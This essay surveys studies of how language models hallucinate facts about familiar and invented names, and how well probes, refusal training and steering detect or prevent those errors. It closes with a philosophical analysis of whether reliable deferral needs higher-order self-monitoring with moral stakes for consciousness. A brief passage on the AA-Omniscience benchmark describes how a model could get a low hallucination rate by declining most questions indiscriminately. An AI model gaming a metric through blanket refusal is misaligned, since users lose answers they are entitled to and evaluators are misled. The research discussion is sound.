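Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but has strong links with Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses him to explain why errors about familiar names are hard to detect. A model can use the link with Chicago to answer that Obama studied there, which the paper counts as correct, and use the same link to answer that he was born there. (Obama taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so the first answer is also an error based on a familiar link.) If both answers come from the same process,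 the model's internal states may not reveal which one is wrong. A guess that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland comes from a different process, because the model has nothing to retrieve.

They tested this idea with 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and sorted the answers into three categories:

- Factual associations are correct answers.
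- Associated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend strongly on the name in the prompt.
- Unassociated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend on it much less.

To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention to the name, so that the model could not use it when choosing the next word. They then compared the model's word probabilities before (P) and after (Q) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, this is

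JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

The divergence is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. An error counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. That share depends on the cut-off, which is strict because even some correct answers must fall below it.

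Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The first three are probes on different internal states. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
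| State just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Llama's answer probabilities did not help distinguish associated errors from correct answers, and the probes did only moderately better. Methods that compare repeated answers also performed poorly, which suggests that Llama repeats many of these errors when asked the same question again. The low score for attention is partly a result of the sorting, which selected errors that depend on attention to the name. This concern applies less to the other probes. In a separate test, disrupting the representation of the name had a similar effect on correct answers and associated errors.

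Training a model to decline ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. When they trained it to decline questions that had produced associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

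Associated errors were more common for popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Among roughly the least popular third of subjects, Llama gave 5% correct answers, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. If a detector caught every unassociated error and nothing else, the system would answer 66 of 100 questions about the most popular subjects and get 14 of them wrong. Its error rate would be 21%, much lower than the 48% without the detector but still far too high for most uses.

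These small models complete short factual statements without any reasoning, so their error rates are weak evidence about current leading systems. Comparing the two kinds of error is more informative, because it shows that a detector can look good on average while missing most errors about familiar subjects.

### Familiarity and factual reliability

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, July 2026) distinguishes recognising a person from being right about them. It tested four Polish language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The main questions were about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 with invented Polish names. Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was.

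The study measured how concentrated a layer's activity was just before the model began to answer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²,

and the concentration is Σ pᵢ². Activity spread evenly over 100 neurons gives 0.01, while activity in a single neuron gives 1. Unfamiliar names tended to produce more widely spread activity. The better of this measure and a related one separated famous from invented athletes with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98, and a trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best layer inflates such scores, but shuffled labels rarely gave more than about 0.74. The models' activity also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, so the signal wasn't just a reaction to invented names.

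The smallest model's activations distinguished famous names almost perfectly, but its answers were poor. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them.

| Model | Athletes with five correct answers, strict judging | Athletes with five correct answers, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
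| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

In a typical mistake, the model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but added a world championship he never won. The strict judge also failed some answers because a length limit had cut them off, which is one reason for the second column.

No internal measure reliably predicted which famous athletes a model would get wrong. A probe on the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.93, but the error group had only nine athletes, and probes on other models sometimes did worse than a shuffled-label test. Comparing the meanings of the five answers worked better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 for the three larger models. But that test also included the obscure and invented athletes, which probably made it easier.

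Familiarity is more useful for predicting whether a model will answer correctly when names range from obscure to famous. A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), sorted real Polish people and cities into ten bands by Wikipedia page views. The largest Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time in the lowest band and 68% in the highest. A familiarity probe separated the names the model mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right with an AUROC of 0.76. More exposure in training seems to make a model both more familiar with a name and more likely to know facts about it, so familiarity can help predict knowledge.

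The signal also depends on what each model was trained on. In the seven models with extensive Polish training, the probe's familiarity scores rose with page views, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the five Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlations were at most 0.11. A check based on page views would miss this difference, because page views don't depend on the model.

Models may have internal signals for missing facts as well as for unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma model that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The feature's activation before the model answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Name familiarity may explain some of this, since the questions included both well-known and little-known names. But the result fits the small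 advantage self-probes had over external probes on factual questions, and it is evidence against the view that internal states carry no information about errors beyond whether the name is familiar.

### Having a signal and acting on it

The four Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes. Of these, 840 were about people who don't exist and another 840 were about obscure athletes the models almost certainly knew nothing about. The models refused twice and hedged once, and both refusals came from the largest model. They described invented athletes fluently even though their activations clearly marked the names as unfamiliar.

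Asking for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined to answer in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and seven of the famous ones. Brzezinka therefore attributes Bielik's behaviour to its training rather than to the prompt or the size of the models.

In the follow-up, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models (PLLuM is another Polish family) each gave 1,600 answers without refusing. Yet probes on their activations separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Part of that separation may come from spelling, because a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79.

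Brzezinka also tested whether changing the familiarity signal would change Gemma's refusals. The method takes the average activations for famous athletes, subtracts the average for unfamiliar ones, and scales the result to unit length to give a direction d. While the model writes, it replaces the activations h at one layer with

h + α × rms(h) × d,

where rms(h) is the typical size of the activations and α sets the strength and direction of the change. Pushing famous names towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented names towards "familiar" lowered them from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote confident biographies. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the text to nonsense.

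This shows that the familiarity direction can control refusals in one model, on questions about athletes. It doesn't show that the direction normally controls Gemma's refusals, because the intervention acted on every word of the answer as well as on the prompt. The test also used the same names that had defined the direction. Gemma's ordinary refusals depended heavily on the topic. It declined between 52% and 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities, which looks more like a general tendency to refuse biographical questions than an assessment of each fact.

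Deferral is easier to arrange when the model has an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar but answers anyway. Engineers can read that signal with a probe and send questions about unfamiliar names to a person or a search engine before the model writes anything. The probe can't recover information that the signal doesn't contain, so it would let through the false claim that Lewandowski won a world championship.

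### Fame, facts and the kind of question

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether famous names cause errors, as the Obama example might suggest. They used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist it described. They tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, most at both low and high levels of reasoning, and all without web search.

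Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Hu and colleagues also asked the models directly about the deciding facts. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and the level of reasoning, the model answered both direct questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight settings and never exceeded 3.4%. A model can thus fail a question because it doesn't use facts it already has.

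The wrong candidate was the more famous scientist in 61% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time when they were not. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as a prize or an institution, and not from fame in general.

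This is compatible with the results of Cheang and colleagues, who found that the total error rate fell from 95% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular, while associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. A model can therefore make fewer errors on popular subjects even though a larger share of those errors is hard to detect.

Hu and colleagues also offer a formal explanation. Let π_s be how often the misleading link appears in training and π* how often the correct one does, and let c_s and c* be how strongly each link leads to its answer. Then, roughly,

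odds of the wrong answer ≈ (π_s / π*) × (c_s / c*).

If the misleading link is ten times as common as the other and equally strong, the odds favour the wrong answer ten to one. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two links, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. Nobody has measured these frequencies for the models tested.

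Standard detectors did poorly on the scientist questions. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, three detectors that read internal states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and three that measured uncertainty scored 0.53 to 0.58. A fact-checking model that could read both scientists' profiles reached 0.99. The fact-checking model had far more information, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but it shows how much easier these errors are to catch with reliable evidence.

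The type of fact requested also matters, even when the name is unknown. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four small models 3,000 questions covering 15 types of relation. The subjects were invented, so any definite answer was an error. For example, one model answered that Tedoso Hall is in the United States.

They suspected that models answer more readily when a relation is nearly linear, meaning that one formula converts a model's representation of the subject, s, into an approximate representation of the answer:

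ô = Ws + b.

They fitted W and b to real examples of each relation and measured how much closer ô was to the true answer's representation than s was. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the one between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62. The more linear a relation was, the more often models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the 15 relations.

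Lu and colleagues propose that a linear relation gives the model a plausible answer for any subject, real or not. Accuracy on real subjects was also higher for more linear relations, so the same structure can help when the model has the fact. The evidence is only correlational, and a simpler possibility is that some answers are easier to guess. A country is easier to guess than a chief executive, for example, because there are about 200 countries but millions of chief executives. The correlation held under some simple controls for this, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations. Under either one, a model's tendency to decline depends on more than whether it recognises the name.

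### How often leading models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) tests the behaviour of leading models with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and treats a refusal as neutral. A test that counts only correct answers encourages guessing, because it scores a wrong answer the same as a refusal. When the firm introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

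The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals).

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort still guessed on 51% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that this improvement did not reduce accuracy. Models' knowledge is also far from complete. The highest accuracy on the firm's September 2026 leaderboard was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

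A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions, even if it can't tell which answers it knows. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that presumably declined nearly everything it couldn't answer and perhaps much that it could. A model that declined every question would score zero, however many answers it knew. If a model that knew 600 of 1,000 answers declined 900 questions at random and answered the other 100, it would get about 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 40 wrong answers out of the 940 questions it didn't get right, or about 4%.

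That trick would show up in the model's accuracy, which would be only 6%. Suppose instead that two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 4% and the other 51%. The first gives 20 wrong answers and declines 480 questions, while the second gives 255 wrong answers and declines 245. The first is much safer to rely on, because about 4% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 34% for the second.

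To find out how well the first model judges its own knowledge, researchers still need to examine the 480 questions it declined, which they could do by requiring it to answer them. If it got only ten right, its refusals closely matched the gaps in its knowledge. If it got 240 right, half of its refusals were unnecessary, and general caution accounted for much of the low rate.

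## Whether reliable deferral requires higher-order monitoring

A model that declines exactly the questions it can't answer appears to have information about itself. If safe deferral depends on that information, designers who want reliable systems may have to build ones that monitor their own states.

1. Novelty checks accept some inputs that the model gets wrong.
2. Catching those errors takes information about the particular model.
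3. That information has to come from the model's assessment of itself.
4. Self-assessment is higher-order monitoring, in which a system represents or tracks its own states.
5. So safety makes higher-order monitoring hard to avoid.

The example of a network labelling a frog as a ship is enough to show that novelty checks miss errors. The example of two hospitals whose networks misread different X-rays shows why catching such errors generally requires information about the model. The rest of the argument is much less certain.

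### Why anyone would want to avoid it

The conclusion raises a concern beyond engineering because some theories of consciousness give higher-order monitoring a special role. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state, such as seeing red, is conscious only if one is in some way aware of being in it. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (Rosenthal, 2026) explains that most versions posit a separate mental state that supplies this awareness. If such a theory is right, a machine that represents its own states has at least one ingredient of consciousness, and people might come to owe it moral consideration.

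One version, perceptual reality monitoring theory, comes especially close to deferral. Activity in a perceptual system can come from the outside world, imagination or random noise, and the theory holds that a perception is conscious when an automatic mechanism identifies it as reliable. Butlin, Long and co-authors drew on this idea for their list of indicators of consciousness in AI, which includes metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs* picks this indicator as a starting point for testing language models. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which looks for features that rival theories share, also includes metacognitive knowledge and control among its indicators.

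Perceptual reality monitoring theory requires more than a monitor that flags unreliable outputs from a camera system, though such a monitor sounds a lot like this indicator. The system must also form beliefs and choose actions in a general way, and it must be strongly disposed to believe what the monitor marks as reliable. A threshold that sends a blurred picture to a person meets neither requirement.

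The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Conscious machines might one day exist in enormous numbers and suffer, and without a good theory of consciousness nobody can calculate that risk. Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering:

- The system is conscious.
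- It has a conscious model of itself.
- That model includes states of negative value, such as frustrated preferences.
- The system can't experience those states as mere representations, so it can't distance itself from them.

Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering, and a deferral score by itself meets none of them. Even Metzinger's provisional definition of consciousness requires much more than a score. The system must have an integrated model of everything it could attend to, and it must have made that model part of the space being modeled.

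Metzinger would ban the deliberate creation of conscious selves, however rudimentary. But he also describes a possible machine with a "system model" that it recognises as a model and doesn't identify with. It could represent its own frustrated preferences without suffering from them. His proposal therefore doesn't rule out self-monitoring as such. Someone who accepts perceptual reality monitoring theory might still think that building a reliability monitor into a general agent knowingly risks consciousness, and so falls under the ban.

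Other writers disagree about whether to avoid these features. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could keep the useful function of pain without the suffering. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case rests on a category error. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) speculates that its model of the brain could lead to AI with both metacognition and consciousness. None of these works seems to discuss deferral, so any conclusion about it drawn from them is an inference.

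*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) found that metacognitive self-reflection in a system's text significantly influenced how conscious people judged it to be. A message such as "I'm not sure I remember this correctly" could therefore mislead users, whatever is going on inside the model. Designers can avoid this problem by instead telling users that a person will review the case.

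### Whether the information has to come from the model

Information about a model can come from outside that model. In mathematics, outside assessors did about as well as probes on the model's own states, and on facts they did only slightly worse.

To defend the claim that reliable deferral requires self-assessment, one would have to show that a system makes some errors that no external check with a record of practical size could detect, and that the system is unsafe unless it catches them itself. Gaps in factual memory are the best candidates for such errors, but facts are also what a system can most easily look up.

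A defender might instead argue that when engineers install an assessor next to a model and let it decide when to defer, the two form a larger system in which one part tracks the reliability of another. The assessor being a separate component doesn't by itself rule out higher-order monitoring, because most higher-order theories also posit a higher-order state distinct from the state it is about.

Treating the model and its assessor as one system can't be enough by itself. If it were, a hospital that audits its radiologists would be monitoring its own mental states. On perceptual reality monitoring theory, the effect of the monitor's verdict matters. If the assessor only sends a scan to a radiologist, the verdict never reaches the model, so it doesn't affect what the model does next. An AI agent that receives the warning, revises its plan and carries on looks more like what the theory describes.

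Designers who want to avoid meeting these theories' criteria therefore have a reason to place the assessor after the model, where it can stop an output but can't send information back. The language models in Theron's experiment corrected more of their mistakes when they received a low confidence figure at the right moment, and this placement gives up that benefit. Deferral doesn't need it, because a person takes over the case.

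### Tracking a state and representing it

The argument's definition of higher-order monitoring covers both tracking and representing, which makes the claim that self-assessment is higher-order monitoring look stronger than it is. If tracking is enough, the claim is almost trivially true, since any useful confidence score rises and falls with the model's reliability. But a car's temperature gauge also tracks the state of the engine, and nobody thinks the car is aware of its engine. Most higher-order theories require representation, which a confidence score may not involve.

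Researchers who study animals have argued over this gap for years. In a typical experiment, a macaque judges whether a box on a screen contains few or many lit dots. A correct answer earns food and a wrong one leads to a wait. The macaque can also skip to the next trial, and most macaques do so more often when the judgement is hard. The psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues, who ran many of these experiments, take this as evidence that the animals monitor their own uncertainty.

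Carruthers and Williams think the macaques are estimating risk. On their account, a macaque faced with a hard choice imagines giving each answer, expects a wait in both cases, and finds skipping more attractive. The macaque is thinking about answers, food and waiting, not about its own state of mind.

They support this with a finding about capuchin monkeys, which at first did not use the skip option adaptively. With two possible answers, a monkey that guesses still gets food half the time. When experimenters increased the number of options to six, guessing succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the capuchins began to skip adaptively. This fits the risk account, but an animal that monitors its uncertainty would also have more reason to skip when unsure if guessing rarely earned food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* treats risk tolerance as a possible influence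 on metacognitive responses rather than a rival explanation of them.

A study of people provides stronger evidence. Carruthers had predicted that people who have trouble representing mental states would still skip hard trials sensibly but be worse at judging their own uncertainty. In 2019 Carruthers, Williams and three colleagues tested adults with and without autism on a skipping task modelled on the animal experiments, and asked them to rate their confidence in a separate task. The autistic group skipped as well as the others but was worse at rating confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. Carruthers and Williams concede that skipping might still rely on a separate, implicit kind of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe in one.

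Smith's side of the debate has mostly argued against the view that monkeys skip hard trials through simple conditioning, having merely learned to avoid certain pictures. Monkeys skip hard trials even when skipping earns no food, when feedback comes only after a whole block of trials, and in some memory tests with no stimulus on the screen. Carruthers agrees that these results are strong evidence against simple conditioning. But they don't rule out the explanation that monkeys are estimating risk, since that is not simple conditioning either.

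Mathematical models of the monkeys' choices don't settle the question. In one experiment, a macaque made about 3,000 judgements of boxes at 60 levels of density. An associative model, in which past errors weaken a response, predicted the monkey's response rates with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. A model based on monitoring uncertainty had an average error of 1.4 points. Each model had two adjustable numbers. In the uncertainty model, these were density levels, 27.1 and 34.2, and the monkey skipped any box that seemed to fall between them. Carruthers could accept that rule unchanged, because it can be read as a rule about dots.

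Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues for a middle position, that animals and young children monitor their own thinking without representing mental states as mental states. They rely on features of their thinking such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives it brings to mind. In one experiment, children of about three and a half gave unreliable confidence ratings when asked, but looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence when they had remembered correctly. Against the risk account, Proust cites recordings from monkeys in which brain activity before any feedback distinguished correct from incorrect trials rather than large from small rewards.

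Softmax confidence and agreement between samples resemble the cues Proust describes, since they reflect how the model processed an input. On Proust's account, using them would count as metacognition. But Proust agrees with Carruthers that feelings of uncertainty don't represent thoughts as thoughts, and a bare confidence score presumably doesn't either. Both sides of the dispute therefore give some support to the view that a system can defer well without higher-order representation.

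Following Koriat, Proust holds that feelings of uncertainty must be conscious to guide flexible decisions, because they let an animal weigh confidence against rewards and dangers. If that were true of machines, a system might have morally important states without any higher-order representation. The argument seems unlikely to apply to a fixed threshold, which doesn't weigh anything, but it might apply to an agent that constantly balances its confidence against other goals.

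### Metacognition without higher-order awareness

Even a system that represents its own reliability might lack the kind of awareness that higher-order theories require. Rosenthal, who developed one of the main versions, calls that awareness "plainly different from metacognition". People can be aware of a thought without being able to assess it. They can also monitor thoughts they are wholly unaware of, as when the solution to an abandoned problem suddenly comes to mind. Rosenthal infers that the steps leading to the solution must have occurred unconsciously and been unconsciously monitored for relevance.

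This is a good reason to doubt that error prediction is enough for consciousness on Rosenthal's theory. It doesn't apply to perceptual reality monitoring theory, which ties consciousness to a mechanism that assesses reliability. Designers therefore can't rely on this reason without taking sides among higher-order theories.

*Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes metacognition from consciousness. It defines metacognition as self-knowledge shared by several parts of a system, which therefore survives if the system is divided. Consciousness, on this view, is self-knowledge that only the whole system has, so a machine could monitor itself perfectly and still lack experience. The proposal is new and speculative, but it shows that a theory built around self-knowledge needn't treat an error monitor as a sign of consciousness.

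### An agent without its self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested what happens when an artificial agent loses the part that monitors it. The agents moved around a simple grid, saw a noisy cue and reported which of two types it was. On half the trials, they also gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which earned +1 for a correct report and −1 for a wrong one. Lower confidence counted as opting out and earned 0.

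Each agent had a self-model that compressed information about the agent's memory, intended action and uncertainty into a short summary. A separate output turned that summary into a confidence, and Phua trained it to predict whether the agent's answer would be correct. The agent chose its answer without using the self-model. After training, Phua replaced the summary with zeros and changed nothing else. The averages for 20 agents were as follows:

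| | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUROC of the agent's confidence | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Without the self-model, confidence stayed near 0.54 whatever the agent had seen. This is above the betting threshold, so the agent would bet on almost every trial, including the ones it got wrong. It could still do the task, but its confidence no longer indicated when to opt out.

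This result was largely built into the design, because the confidence output got its information only through the self-model. The experiment shows that this agent needed its self-model for deferral but not for the task. It doesn't show that every design needs one, because Phua could have connected the confidence output directly to the agent's memory. One of the control tests suggests that this might have worked reasonably well. A standard compression method, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using information about correctness, predicted the agent's errors with an AUROC only about five points lower than the self-model's.

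A self-model did not guarantee sensible deferral either. When Phua left it in place but disabled the shared memory it monitored, the AUROC fell to 0.49. The agents opted out of only 13.6% of trials, up from 4.4% with the memory working.

Phua compares the agents without self-models to people with blindsight, who respond to things they report not seeing, and stresses that none of the agents is conscious. The comparison is disputable because *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* describes blindsight as a condition in which metacognitive reports partly survive. Phua also concludes that reliable AI functionally requires metacognitive capacity. That may be right if it means only that a reliable system needs some usable estimate of its errors, but results from these small agents don't establish where that estimate must come from.

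### A designer's options

Anyone who argues that safety makes higher-order monitoring hard to avoid must also show that the alternatives are too weak or require too many resources, which depends on the task.

| Option | Errors it can catch | Main cost | Higher-order monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | Errors that cluster in conditions engineers can describe, such as darkness or steep angles | Lower coverage, and testing to find the conditions | No |
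| Outside assessor | Errors that resemble recorded failures, or on which other models disagree | Labelled failures, and new tests when the model or the questions change | Not in the model; debatable for the model and assessor together |
| Checking answers against sources | Errors that available evidence contradicts, however confident the model is | Time and computation for every check | No, unless the model's confidence decides what to check |
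| Self-assessment | Slips, unfamiliar names and some misconceptions | Often little computation, but false alarms and missed misconceptions | Yes if tracking is enough; not necessarily if it takes representation |

Engineers can write down a runway detector's operating conditions, but the detector has no time to consult a source during the landing. The natural choice is therefore to restrict it to narrow conditions and use an outside assessor, with a pilot to take over. Nobody can list a general assistant's operating conditions in advance, but the assistant can often look up a fact or run code.

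Chuprov and colleagues object that generating answers and then verifying them takes a lot of computation and is often infeasible in real-time and safety-critical settings. They propose that the system monitor itself to decide where extra computation is worthwhile. Confident errors would escape this check, so a designer might instead choose which cases to verify by what is at stake. For example, a bank could verify every payment above $10,000 and a random sample of the rest, without using the model's confidence.

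If a designer can combine options, the question becomes how many extra reviews it takes to avoid self-assessment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases and its operator can tolerate 60. An outside assessor might have to defer on 2,000 cases to catch the other 240, while an assessor that also used the model's confidence might need to defer on only 1,600. Avoiding self-assessment would then require 400 extra reviews, or about 33 hours of work at five minutes each. An operator who took the moral risk seriously might well accept that extra work.

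Self-assessment might help less under a much stricter limit, because more of the remaining errors would be confident ones. So the case for self-assessment isn't necessarily strongest where safety requirements are highest.

Higher-order monitoring could still be hard to avoid, largely regardless of which safeguard the designer chooses. Ordinary training apparently gave some language models an unintended internal signal for unfamiliar names, and the signal would remain even if nothing read it. Whether it amounts to higher-order monitoring depends again on the difference between tracking and representing. But a designer who wants to add as little self-monitoring as possible has some reason to read such signals with a separate probe, which leaves the model unchanged, instead of training the model to report its own uncertainty.
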